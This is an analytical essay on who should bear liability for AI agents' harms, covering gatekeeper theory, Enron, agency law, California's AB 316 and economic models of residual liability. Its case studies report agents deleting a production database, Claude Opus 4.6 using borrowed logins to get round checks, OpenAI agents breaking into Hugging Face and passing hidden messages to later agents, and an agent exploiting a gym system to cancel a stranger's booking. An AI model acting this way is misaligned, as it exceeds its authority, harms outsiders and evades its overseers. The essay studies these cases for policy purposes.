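A badly chosen rule can discourage checking altogether. Zittrain recounts two American cases over defamatory posts by customers of early online services. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court wrongly believed the company had no way to screen what people uploaded. In 1995, a court held Prodigy to a publisher's standard because the company did screen its message boards. The court acknowledged that services might respond by screening less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996.

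### How the auditors failed at Enron

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and overstated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. Coffee treats it as the model case of gatekeeper failure, but he also calls it "maddeningly idiosyncratic" and warns that one such company can't prove corporate governance in general was failing.

Fear of punishment did not keep Enron's managers honest. Coffee traced the scandals of that period to changes in managers' incentives since the 1980s, according to a report of his speech in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication. Companies had tied executives' pay to the share price. An executive paid this way gains from inflated profits immediately, while any penalty comes later, if at all.

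Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was supposed to be the answer to this. American law required an independent audit, so Enron needed Andersen's approval. *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby 2006) quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 statement that an auditor's "public watchdog" function demands total independence from the client. But Enron paid Andersen for both audits and consulting. Kraakman's reliability condition requires a gatekeeper that can and will stop the wrong, and Andersen had the power to stop it but didn't use it.

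Laby argues that gatekeepers who serve a client's aims, as lawyers do, are worse at gatekeeping than independent ones, because loyalty biases their judgment without their noticing. His main example of independent gatekeepers is auditors. The Enron case suggests that a legal duty of independence doesn't achieve much if the client still pays the gatekeeper.

Other gatekeepers did no better. Alzola notes in *Beware of the Watchdog* that the major credit-rating agencies rated Enron's debt as investment grade, meaning fairly safe, until four days before the bankruptcy. Enron was one of many companies with bad accounts. The US Government Accountability Office counted 92 announcements in 1997 that a company was correcting its published accounts, and the number had grown to 523 by September 2005, according to Beuerle (2017). Some of that rise may be due to stricter checking after the scandals, which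 would catch more errors.

Some frauds are too expensive for an auditor to uncover. Partnoy describes Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and creating a second set of books. He thinks uncovering this would have cost any gatekeeper so much that neither the search nor a later lawsuit over the auditor's failure would have been worth the money. This case fails the cost condition, and making the auditor liable would mostly have made audits more expensive.

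Andersen failed as Enron's gatekeeper even though it faced both a legal threat and the loss of its reputation. Accountants could already be liable for negligence and fraud, and Andersen had one of the best names in accounting, which it lost along with most of its clients in 2002. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that the legal threat is weaker than it looks, since courts often refuse to let a company that took part in a wrong sue the adviser who failed to stop it. Congress's main response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, dealt largely with auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. It created a board to inspect auditors, restricted the consulting they could sell to those companies, and required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate.

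### When nobody meant any harm

Kraakman's theory is about people who knowingly do wrong, so it fits without changes only when somebody deliberately uses an agent to do harm. Nobody at PocketOS wanted to delete the database, and the agent isn't a person a court could find guilty. In the furniture shop example, the fraudster who sent the fake invoice is a wrongdoer, but the payment comes from an honest shop through an honest bank.

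Other writers have already extended the theory beyond wrongdoers. *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers* (2014) applies it to those who can refuse to prescribe or pay for a medicine, while conceding that they are "at the fringe of his analysis". Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, treats gatekeepers as people who take precautions and compares them with victims who do the same. Ganuza and Gómez's model doesn't depend on anyone's intentions either, because it takes the managers' behaviour as fixed and calculates only how much checking is worthwhile. The formula stays the same if *p* is the probability that an agent's request is a mistake.

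The deterrence condition needs the most rewriting. Penalties can't deter a language model the way prison deters an executive, so they have to work through the people who build, run or use it. For a deployer, the condition becomes whether making the deployer pay still leaves too much harm unprevented. It may, either because the deployer lacks the assets to pay damages or because even a careful deployer couldn't have foreseen the particular action.

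The case for a gatekeeper is also stronger when the loss falls on strangers than when it falls on the deployer. A dishonest manager gains from fraud, but a deployer whose agent deletes the deployer's own data gains nothing and already has good reason to prevent it. Extra penalties would add little in that case, though the deployer may still not know how to prevent the loss.

Reliability becomes easier to achieve in one respect, because a deployer who is about to lose a database would welcome the interruption, whereas a fraudster would try to get round the gatekeeper. But deployers have other reasons to avoid checks. Approval prompts are tedious, and a user who is tired of them can switch to "Run Everything" or to a competing product that has fewer prompts. The agent may also find a way round the check by itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with borrowed logins in Anthropic's trials. So a gatekeeper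 still has to be hard to avoid.

The cost condition still applies, but detecting a mistake is different from detecting guilt. An auditor can look for signs of concealment, such as missing invoices or a manager who won't answer questions. A mistaken request from a real customer shows no such signs. But nobody is trying to deceive the gatekeeper, so it could ask the deployer what the agent is supposed to do and expect an honest answer.

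Kraakman's condition about private incentives needs no rewriting. It is the same claim as the third step in the argument for a legal duty, which is that nobody will adequately replace the human check without legal pressure.

### Whether companies would check anyway

The events after the PocketOS deletion count against that claim. Railway extended its delay to the API within days, without a court ordering it to. A cloud host that loses its customers' data will soon lose those customers, so it has good commercial reasons to prevent accidents.

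Those reasons have gaps, however. Railway had not yet extended the delay when PocketOS lost its data, although an earlier customer had lost data the same way. Market pressure comes from customers, so people outside the contract can apply little of it. Someone whose car booking disappears can stop using the rental business but has no account with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic to cancel. And a company's reputation suffers only if the public can tell it was at fault. Outsiders don't know PocketOS's approval setting, so Cursor may have received more or less blame than it deserved.

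Companies also have a commercial reason to check less. Users notice every prompt that interrupts them but never see the accidents that the prompts prevented. Of two otherwise equal products, the one that interrupts less will probably sell better, until something goes badly wrong. Cursor's move to automatic review might be an improvement in safety or a response to commercial pressure, and could easily be both.

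The claim is therefore plausible for harm to outsiders and for failures that are rare or hard to trace. It is much weaker for obvious losses to a company's own paying customers. Even where legal pressure is needed, it may not work. Cunningham, reviewing the literature on financial gatekeepers, finds that the threat of liability can discourage them from offering useful services such as fraud detection.

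### Five questions for every candidate

The conditions on incentives, reliability and cost can be rephrased as questions about a particular company, but the deterrence condition is about the deployer and determines whether anyone else is needed.

1. **Can it see the harm coming?** It needs enough information, before the action takes effect, to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Knowing that agents sometimes delete databases doesn't tell anyone that this deletion is a mistake.
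2. **Can it stop the action?** Advice to the model doesn't count, since the model may ignore it. The company has to control something without which the action can't happen, such as the program that executes a command or the server that receives it.
3. **Can a deployer go round it?** A deployer might turn the check off, choose a laxer competitor, or run a freely available model on its own computers.
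4. **What does checking cost?** This includes staff and software, and also the delays and refusals that fall on people whose requests were fine.
5. **Does it profit from not checking?** A company that earns money on every action, or that sells its product on speed, has a reason to let doubtful actions through.

Doing well on one test can't make up for doing terribly on another. Suppose a company recognises a share *s* of harmful actions, can block a share *b* of those, and covers a share *c* of agents because the other agents' deployers bypass it. If these shares are independent, the company prevents *s* × *b* × *c* of the harm. A company that recognises 50% of harmful actions, can block 90% of those and covers 80% of agents prevents 36% of the harm. One that covers every agent and can block everything it recognises, but recognises only 5% of harmful actions, prevents 5%.

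This arithmetic applies only partly to a delay like Railway's, because the customer is the one who spots the mistake. Here *s* is the share of mistakes that customers notice before the delay ends, which could be high for a missing production database and low for a few altered records.

The fifth question doesn't appear in the formula because it affects how hard the company will try. Andersen could have blocked the release of Enron's accounts and had unusual access to the books, so it would have scored well on the formula. But its fees gave it a reason not to use that power or access.

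### Is it fair, and is it cheaper?

Alzola objects that gatekeeper liability is unfair. He argues that people have a primary duty not to harm others, and a gatekeeper's duty arises only because somebody else has broken it. Holding the gatekeeper liable therefore targets an intermediary instead of the wrongdoer. He also doubts that a company is obliged to prevent a harm just because it could. He compares gatekeepers to party hosts, among others. By January 2013, 28 American states had laws that made hosts liable for damage or injuries their drunken guests caused to other people.

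One reply is that a gatekeeper is rarely just a bystander. The host poured the drinks, and Cursor and Anthropic sell the agent that ran the command. They profit from its work, so it isn't obviously unfair to make them bear some of its costs. This reply is less convincing for Railway, which did not supply the agent and handled its request like any other.

Alzola's objection also applies differently when there is no wrongdoer. If an agent makes an honest mistake, holding an intermediary responsible doesn't let a guilty person off. Somebody innocent will bear the loss in any case, and the person whose booking vanished has the least connection to the mistake. But it might then be fairer for the deployer to pay, since it chose to use an agent and expected to benefit. The objection is therefore more useful for deciding who should pay first than for ruling out gatekeepers.

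He also objects that gatekeeper liability has bad side effects. After the reforms that followed Enron, a member of the American board that oversees auditors said some small public companies were finding it harder to hire one of the four largest audit firms. A bank that had to pay for agents' mistakes might similarly turn away small businesses that use agents, including careful ones. This harm belongs under the fourth question, and it's easy to miss because the businesses turned away never become customers.

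*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) sets a harder test. Gatekeeper liability supplements the direct liability of the people and firms that do wrong. Tuch thinks the law should add it only if the two together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this depends on so many conditions that a sceptical policymaker may never be satisfied.

Tuch uses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to illustrate the difficulty. They would require gatekeepers to report suspicious clients to a regulator, and would give those who report in good faith immunity from later claims. Tuch imagines an underwriter that suspects fraud early and reports it. If courts read the immunity narrowly, the underwriter must still investigate to protect itself under existing law, and may have to investigate harder because its report proves it saw warning signs. If courts read the immunity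 broadly, the underwriter is safe once it has reported and has less reason to keep investigating.

Tuch still supports the proposal, so he evidently doesn't think uncertainty should rule out every new duty. He would extend it to encourage gatekeepers on the same deal to share information, since none of them may suspect anything until they combine what they know. The companies around PocketOS were in that position, because Cursor could see the task and Railway could see which volume it was.

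Showing that a gatekeeper could have prevented a particular disaster isn't enough to pass his test. If making deployers pay would already prevent 70% of the losses from agents' mistakes, a gatekeeper can prevent at most the other 30%, yet it has to check harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Nobody has measured what share of losses from AI agents making deployers pay would prevent. The share will probably be lower for deployers who can't pay or don't understand what they have authorised, so a gatekeeper could help most in those cases.

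## The case for leaving responsibility with the deployer

One view is that whoever deploys an AI agent should be responsible for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Making deployers pay for the harm their agents cause might prevent so much of it that a gatekeeper would have little left to prevent.

The deployer chooses the task, grants the access and gets the benefit. If the furniture shop gives an agent its bank login to save the bookkeeper an hour a week, it would be odd to let the shop pass the cost of a wrong payment to somebody else. The shop also knows what that hour is worth, so if it has to pay for the agent's mistakes, it can compare their cost with the value of the time saved and decide whether to use the agent. The bank and the model developer can't make that comparison because they don't know what the shop gains.

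Deployer liability also stops people from avoiding responsibility by replacing staff with software. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many legal rules depend on intent. AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, so a person who used one might escape those rules. A shop that is liable for a careless bookkeeper's mistakes should also be liable for the mistakes of software that replaces her.

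The approach is also cheap to run, because a court gets involved only after something has gone wrong.

### Employers, principals and electronic agents

The closest legal parallel is an employer's liability for its staff. If a shop's delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist on his rounds, the shop has to pay, even if it chose a good driver and trained him well. American lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The employer is strictly liable, but normally only if the driver did something wrong in the course of his job. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong, so a court applying the rule would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. Judges could do that, but it would extend the existing law.

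Agency law is broader. It deals with a principal, an agent (in the older sense, a person) who acts on the principal's behalf and under its control, and a third party with whom the agent deals. Suppose the shop tells its buyer to spend at most £5,000 on oak, and she orders £8,000 worth from a supplier who has dealt with her for years and knows nothing of the limit. The shop will usually have to pay, because it let her appear to have the authority.

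In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws principles for AI from agency law without claiming that it applies directly. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the American rules, only people and organisations with legal capacity can be agents. The rules make a principal liable for wrongs that fall within the authority it actually gave the agent, and for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. The negligence rule would need little change to suit AI, because the carelessness is the deployer's own and liability doesn't depend on software being capable of wrongdoing.

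The rule about authority has a serious gap, because a deployer could say that the agent had gone beyond its instructions. A deployer in PocketOS's position could say this, since nobody there authorised a deletion. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that tying liability to control would let operators escape it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The case for deployer liability is therefore stronger if it rests on the decision to use an agent at all, rather than on permission for each action.

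American contract law already places responsibility with the deployer. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes two statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, that cover contracts formed by "electronic agents", including systems that no human supervises at the time. The decision to use the system for transactions supplies the intent a contract needs. Courts never required proof of private intentions. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller claimed he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. In Australia, the law firm Thomson Geer warns companies that contracts made by an AI agent may bind them even when the agent exceeds its instructions.

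So if the shop's agent orders six tonnes of oak when it should have ordered four, the supplier can probably hold the shop to the order. These rules protect people who reached an agreement with the agent. Anyone else it harms has to rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

The best-known case in which a company tried to blame its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, set out elsewhere on the site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

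Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, by the lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), recounts that the tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The chatbot only gave advice, so Moffatt was a human intermediary who could have checked the policy before buying. The tribunal still held the airline liable. If a company is responsible when a customer chooses to believe its chatbot, it has even less excuse when its agent acts directly. But the decision doesn't support strict liability, because the tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision also concerned a simple consumer complaint and doesn't bind courts in the United States.

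California put a similar idea into law with AB 316, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025. The statute created section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". PocketOS used the agent that deleted its data, and Anthropic developed the model. Cursor, which built the product around the model, would probably count as a developer too. Railway did not develop, modify or use that agent, so the ban would not apply to it.

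The statute leaves most other arguments open. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that no one could have foreseen it, or that others were partly to blame. Lee and colleagues stress that the statute doesn't create strict liability. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that Californians were already responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". A victim who can't prove such a lapse will generally still lose. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless opposed the bill.

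English lawyers have reached a similar position without a statute. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* reports that in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The statement does not treat AI as a legal person, and it describes how businesses and individuals could be liable for harm they did not intend. It is not binding, but another law firm, Pinsent Masons, expects it to influence courts.

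Gervais and Nay supply a theory for this. They call AI systems phantoms because the systems affect people's legal rights but can't bear responsibility. In two experiments, they found that agents kept pursuing a goal through a series of failures and produced negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. So often no human intended the particular act that did the damage. They would still attribute the act to a human or a company, as courts attribute an employee's knowledge to a corporation. They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional. Lee and colleagues list these as the agent's autonomy, its persistence, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and the setting in which it works.

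That would close the loophole that worried Ayres and Balkin, but it doesn't show that the deployer should be the one to pay. Gervais and Nay's approach could attribute an agent's conduct to its developer as easily as to its user, and AB 316 covers both. Almost everyone agrees that some person or company must answer for what an agent does. An argument for choosing the deployer must also show that deployers can do something about the harm.

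### How much a deployer controls

Kolt finds agency law most useful for deciding what an agent may do. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't say which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. Human agents also get vague instructions, and the law requires them to reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes to ask. Developers could try to train AI agents to do the same. Kolt would also like AI agents to have something like a human agent's duty of loyalty, so that users don't have to list every prohibition in advance.

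He is much less hopeful about enforcing such duties. An employer can reward people for good work, watch for bad work and punish it. An AI agent has no use for a bonus, and one designed to care about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user. Rewards also don't fix incompetence, which is often why AI agents fail, whereas human agents often fail out of self-interest. Fines and disgrace don't deter an AI agent either. A deployer can switch an agent off, but this may be expensive if the business depends on it.

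Watching agents is difficult even for the companies that know most about them, and a furniture shop could hardly do better. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's testing systems before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agents had been leaving messages with passwords and attack methods for later agents. OpenAI's researchers wiped these messages while dealing with a server failure, without knowing they existed, but within two days the agents had found another way to communicate.

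Kolt's argument weakens the case for deployer liability without refuting it, because the deployer does care about money. A deployer that expects to pay for mistakes can narrow the agent's access, keep backups, buy a better product or continue using a person. But it can't easily correct the agent's judgment the way an employer might correct a careless trainee's.

Some of that judgment comes from companies the deployer never instructs. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), Christina Lee argues that the companies that design, build and market agents keep a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the agents do for users. She calls them shadow principals and thinks agency law has no adequate way to deal with them. At PocketOS, for example, Anthropic's training affected how readily the model would use a token it came across, and Cursor chose the default permissions.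 If principals pay because they control their agents, the deployer in this case had only part of that control.

Christina Lee wants to keep agency law but adapt it to cover AI developers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court has already allowed job applicants to use an agency argument against a software vendor. Her argument supports making developers share liability, but it doesn't excuse the deployer. The developers' influence is incomplete, as she says, and the user still decides what to ask for and which accounts to connect.

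Kolt proposes choosing who pays based on each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to put it right. Deployers have no special status under that standard, and whether they should pay will vary from one deployer to the next.

### Whether the deployer should pay without fault

A negligence rule could leave many victims without compensation, because it's hard to prove what a careful person would have done about software that surprises even its makers. Kolt doubts that liability for such unpredictable agents should be limited to foreseeable harm, as it usually is.

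Some scholars would therefore make deployers strictly liable. Anat Lior, whose work Kolt cites, has argued for this by analogy with an employer's liability for its staff. The victim would still have to show that the agent caused the harm.

Strict liability also affects how much people use agents. Suppose an agent saves the furniture shop £20 a week but causes strangers an average of £30 of harm a week, even when the shop takes every reasonable precaution. The shop would owe nothing under negligence, so it would keep using the agent. Under strict liability, it would have to pay £30 to save £20, so it would stop, which is better for the shop and the strangers taken together.

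But if the agent also gives the shop's customers £15 a week of faster service that the shop can't charge for, the total benefit is £35 and the agent is worth having. Strict liability still makes the shop give it up, because the shop pays for all the harm and keeps only part of the benefit. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls this benefit externalization and considers it one of the few real difficulties that AI creates for tort law, along with the systems' complexity and opacity.

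Otherwise, Herbosch thinks ordinary tort law is adequate. He argues that courts already face uncertainty about cause and effect in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might have got worse even with proper treatment. This is his reply to the many scholars who say that nobody can trace cause and effect through an unpredictable AI system. For developers, he suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which product liability law already covers. He concludes that the law needs targeted changes rather than a new system.

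He also distinguishes victims by how much choice they had. A driver may choose to use a self-driving car, whereas a hospital patient may not know that an AI system was involved in their care. Strict liability is easier to justify for the patient, who could neither refuse the risk nor reduce it. For agents, that suggests strict liability for harm to outsiders, such as the cyclist in the road. Ordinary negligence rules, or a contract, could cover people who knowingly dealt with an agent, such as the shop's customers, who might accept some mistakes in exchange for faster service.

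### A bank, a small firm and a gym member

Suppose a large bank uses an agent to handle account closures, and the agent closes the wrong customer's account. The customer knows to sue the bank, which can pay. The bank's staff can test the agent before using it, limit what it can do and read the developer's safety reports. If the fault lies in the model, the bank is large enough to demand that the developer lower its price, fix the model or promise to cover the bank's losses. The developer then bears a cost even though the customer never sues it. A separate legal duty for the developer or the cloud host would achieve little here, and the bank would still have to investigate the same mistake.

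PocketOS is a harder case because the deployer was also a victim. The risk of losing its own data had not prompted the company to check what its token could do. The threat of damages would have helped only if it had prompted that check.

The rental businesses had contracts with PocketOS but no part in its decision to use the agent. If one of them sued in California, AB 316 would stop PocketOS from arguing that the agent had acted alone. PocketOS could still argue that Railway's confusing tokens were partly to blame. Holding the deployer liable would help the rental businesses by giving them somebody to claim from, but a small software company might not be able to compensate them all.

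The third deployer, an Australian man whom ABC News called Andrew, asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The OECD incident record *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) identifies the underlying model as Anthropic's Claude. The public accounts rely largely on what Andrew told ABC News.

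The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the gym's limit. Andrew then turned to a class with a waiting list. Axios reports that nothing in the system stopped one user from cancelling another's reservation, and that the agent used this to remove a stranger from the list. Information Age quotes the agent's message to Andrew: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The day after the story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published advice noting that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026).

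Andrew's legal position depends on details on which the reports differ. Axios says he asked the agent to move him up the list, but Information Age says he asked whether it could. If he only asked a question, he never told the agent to do anything. But Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says the agent had already told him about the months-ahead bookings, which the gym doesn't allow. If he knew this before he raised the waiting list, he had a warning that the agent would ignore the gym's rules. A court might well find him careless in his second request, about the waiting list, but not in his first.

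AInauten's *AI agents aren't legally responsible for any harm that they cause* summarizes the views of experts quoted in the Australian press, who thought deployers could be liable for such harm, and possibly developers too. Under strict liability, Andrew would owe the stranger something in either case.

But nobody is likely to sue over losing a place in a gym queue. If agents cost 100,000 people £5 each, the total loss is £500,000, but no single claim is worth a lawyer's time. Victims can sometimes combine small claims against one company, but they can't easily do so against 100,000 different deployers. A rule that targets only deployers may therefore mean that almost nobody has to pay for this kind of harm.

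Advice to deployers doesn't fill the gap either. ASD tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and booking an exercise class seems low-risk. It also recommends that a person review an agent's actions, especially where they may affect other users. Such a review would have protected the stranger, but only if Andrew had been willing to approve each step of a task he had handed over because he found it a chore.

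### When the deployer's liability runs out

Judgment-proof deployers, who can't pay the damages they owe, are a particular danger with agents because a person needs very little money to run one. An individual with a subscription and a weak password could accidentally cause a million pounds of damage through an agent, whereas causing that much damage with a truck requires enough money to own or hire one.

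If the deployer could not have known of a danger, the victim bears the loss under a negligence rule. Strict liability at least compensates the victim, but the deployer still doesn't know what to change, so its only sure precaution is to use agents less. What a deployer could have known also depends on who it is. Anthropic had published its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes used other people's logins. It is reasonable to expect a bank's security team to read that report before giving the model access to anything important, but not to expect the same of a man booking a gym class.

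Sometimes the victim can't find the deployer. The stranger at the gym would have seen only that her place was gone, and might have blamed the gym. We know about Andrew because he spoke to a journalist. The gym could perhaps have traced the cancellation to his account, but if the agent had used a stolen login, the gym would have identified the wrong person.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that even identifying the AI system responsible will be unusually difficult, because AI systems have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. What looks like one agent is often a group of copies running on several models. Kolt adds that agents can create further agents to help with a task, and he quotes Zittrain's comparison of abandoned agents to "space junk", satellites that people launched and then forgot.

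Kolt discusses a proposal to log what agents do and give them identifiers, so that others can tell when an agent is involved. A record linking each identifier to a deployer would let victims find who should pay. But deployers who expect to cause harm won't volunteer identifiers, and careless deployers may forget to set them up. The system works only if the services that agents use refuse agents without identifiers, so even a rule that leaves all the liability with deployers may need those services to act as gatekeepers.

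## How the liability rule changes what a gatekeeper does

Once a gatekeeper has been chosen, a liability rule must still set how much the gatekeeper owes when harm gets past it, and whether it can avoid paying by showing that it was careful. A company that owes nothing has little reason to check what agents do, while one that owes the whole loss every time may refuse many harmless actions to be safe. Economists have analyzed this problem for gun makers, social networks and internet providers, usually starting with the case where the person who causes the harm can't pay for it.

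### A penalty limited to what the deployer owns

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were only $30,000, because they would lose everything they own either way. So they will take too little care, and they will take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

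Suppose each action an AI agent takes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing a stranger $50,000, an average loss of $5 per action. A check costs $0.50 per action and prevents 80% of these losses, saving $4. It also blocks 0.5% of harmless actions. If each harmless action is worth $20 to the deployer, blocking them costs another $0.10 on average. The check therefore saves $4 per action and costs $0.60, so it is well worth having.

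A deployer with only $5,000 will skip the check. An accident can cost this deployer at most $5,000, and the stranger bears the other $45,000. The deployer's share averages $0.50 per action, and the check would save 80% of that, or $0.40, but it costs $0.60.

Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence. A deployer who uses the check still has to pay for the accidents it misses under strict liability, but owes nothing under negligence if courts accept the check as reasonable care. A deployer with $7,000 would save $0.70 by using the check under negligence but only $0.56 under strict liability. Since the check costs $0.60, they would use it only under negligence. A deployer with $5,000 would skip it under either rule.

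Insurance doesn't solve this by itself, because people who can't pay have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses the victim would otherwise have borne. Compulsory insurance works if insurers can see how careful each customer is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured customer has no financial reason to take care.

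The law could also require deployers to have a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude people who ought to take part. For example, someone whose agent performs actions worth $20 that cause $5 of harm on average could easily pay for that harm, but might not have the $50,000 in assets that the law requires.

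Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone who has money at stake and some control over the person causing the harm. Ordinary penalties fail to deter a deployer who can't pay, which meets Kraakman's condition, so a gatekeeper could help in this case.

### Charging the seller for the shortfall

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) ask whether a company should pay when a customer using its product harms someone else, by accident or on purpose. For example, a lawnmower might fling a stone into a neighbour's eye, or a customer might use a gun to commit murder.

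Hay and Spier find that the manufacturer should owe nothing if customers can pay for all the harm they cause. Those customers will use the product carefully and pay extra for safety features that reduce what they might owe, and competing manufacturers will supply those features. Customers who can't pay for all the harm prefer a cheaper and more dangerous product, which manufacturers also supply.

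When customers can't pay the full damages, the best rule in the basic model is residual liability, under which the customer pays as much as they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. The customer keeps some reason to be careful, and the manufacturer gains a reason to make the product safer. The price also rises to cover the damages the manufacturer expects to pay, so people who would get little out of the product stop buying it.

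In the agent example, a company liable for the other $45,000 expects to pay $4.50 per action. The check would save it 80% of that, or $3.60, so the company would adopt the check that the deployer skipped, even if it bore the full $0.60 cost.

This rule can go badly wrong when customers differ. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If only customers are liable and they have no money, the product sells for $10 and everyone buys it. Even the harmful customer's purchase yields a net benefit of one cent after subtracting the harm and the cost of production. The total net benefit from all 100 purchases is $296.02.

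If the manufacturer is made liable, the price rises to $13 to cover the average harm of $3 per customer. The 99 harmless customers leave because that is a cent more than the product is worth to them. The manufacturer must then charge the one remaining customer, the harmful one, $310. That customer still buys, and the total benefit falls from $296.02 to one cent.

*Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) makes a similar argument about accountants, underwriters and lawyers. When they raise their fees to cover their liability, the increase may drive out only law-abiding clients, because a client planning a fraud may be willing to pay more. Hamdani weighs this against the benefit of liability, which gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor the clients who remain.

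The same could happen with agents. If a company charged every customer for the average harm, it might lose those whose agents only summarize documents and keep those who give agents unrestricted access to live databases. But Hay and Spier's example assumes the manufacturer can't tell its customers apart and can't make the product safer. A company that runs agents can often see whether a customer has connected a bank account or a production server, and could charge more for those connections or check them more closely.

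Hay and Spier also find that solvent customers can end up worse off. Suppose a manufacturer is liable only for harm caused by customers who turn out to be penniless, and can't identify them in advance. It would like to offer solvent customers a lower price, but penniless ones would ask for it too. In the model, manufacturers separate the two groups by adding more safety features than they should to the product they sell solvent customers, so that penniless customers don't think it's worth the money. By analogy, a bank might end up with an agent so restricted that it was barely useful, because that was the only version its supplier would sell without a large charge for liability.

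### When a platform should pay

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) applies residual liability to a platform, a company that brings two groups together, such as a social network or an online marketplace. Firms pay the platform a price for each interaction with a user. Some firms are safe and others are harmful, and each knows which it is. The platform can keep harmful firms out by raising its price or by auditing, which means spending money to find and block them.

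A firm joins if

*α* − *θw* − *p* ≥ 0,

where *α* is its gain from an interaction, *θ* the probability that the interaction harms the user, *w* the damages the firm would pay, and *p* the platform's price. Harmful firms have a higher *α* and a higher *θ*.

Suppose an honest advertiser gains $4 whenever its advertisement reaches a user, and harms nobody. A fraudulent advertiser gains $8 but has a 10% chance of costing the user $100. On average, the user loses $10 per fraudulent advertisement, which leaves society $2 worse off.

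If advertisers can pay for all the harm they cause, the fraudulent ones stay away, because they would expect to pay $10 in damages to gain $8. The platform then has nobody to block, so making it liable would achieve nothing.

If advertisers can't pay any damages, the platform can charge $4 and both honest and fraudulent advertisers will join. It earns the same from either kind, so it has no reason to spend money on auditing. Raising the price would only drive out the honest ones.

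Liability gives the platform a reason to audit, but full liability would make it audit too much. If the platform owed the whole $100, it would pay an average of $10 in damages on each fraudulent advertisement and collect the $4 price, so it would lose $6, while society loses $2. If it owed $60, it would also lose $2 and would spend the right amount on auditing. The best level of platform liability can therefore be lower than the harm that firms leave unpaid.

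The $60 figure depends on counting the fraudster's profit as a benefit to society, which many people would refuse to do. Without that profit, society loses $6 and full liability is right. Hua and Spier's way of counting is easier to accept for AI agents, because a deployer whose agent makes mistakes is usually honest and the work the agent does for them is a real benefit.

Sometimes the platform can keep harmful firms out without any auditing. If advertisers can pay $50 in damages, a fraudster expects to pay $5, so an advertisement is worth only $3 to them and still $4 to an honest advertiser. A price of $4 then keeps out only the fraudsters. In general, a rising price drives out harmful firms first if firms can pay more than

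(*α*<sub>harmful</sub> − *α*<sub>safe</sub>) / (*θ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *θ*<sub>safe</sub>),

which is $40 here.

The platform may still prefer the lower price. If three advertisers in ten are fraudulent, charging all ten $3 brings in $30, while charging the seven honest ones $4 brings in $28. If the platform is liable for the other $50 of each loss, it expects to pay $15 in damages at the lower price, so it chooses the higher one.

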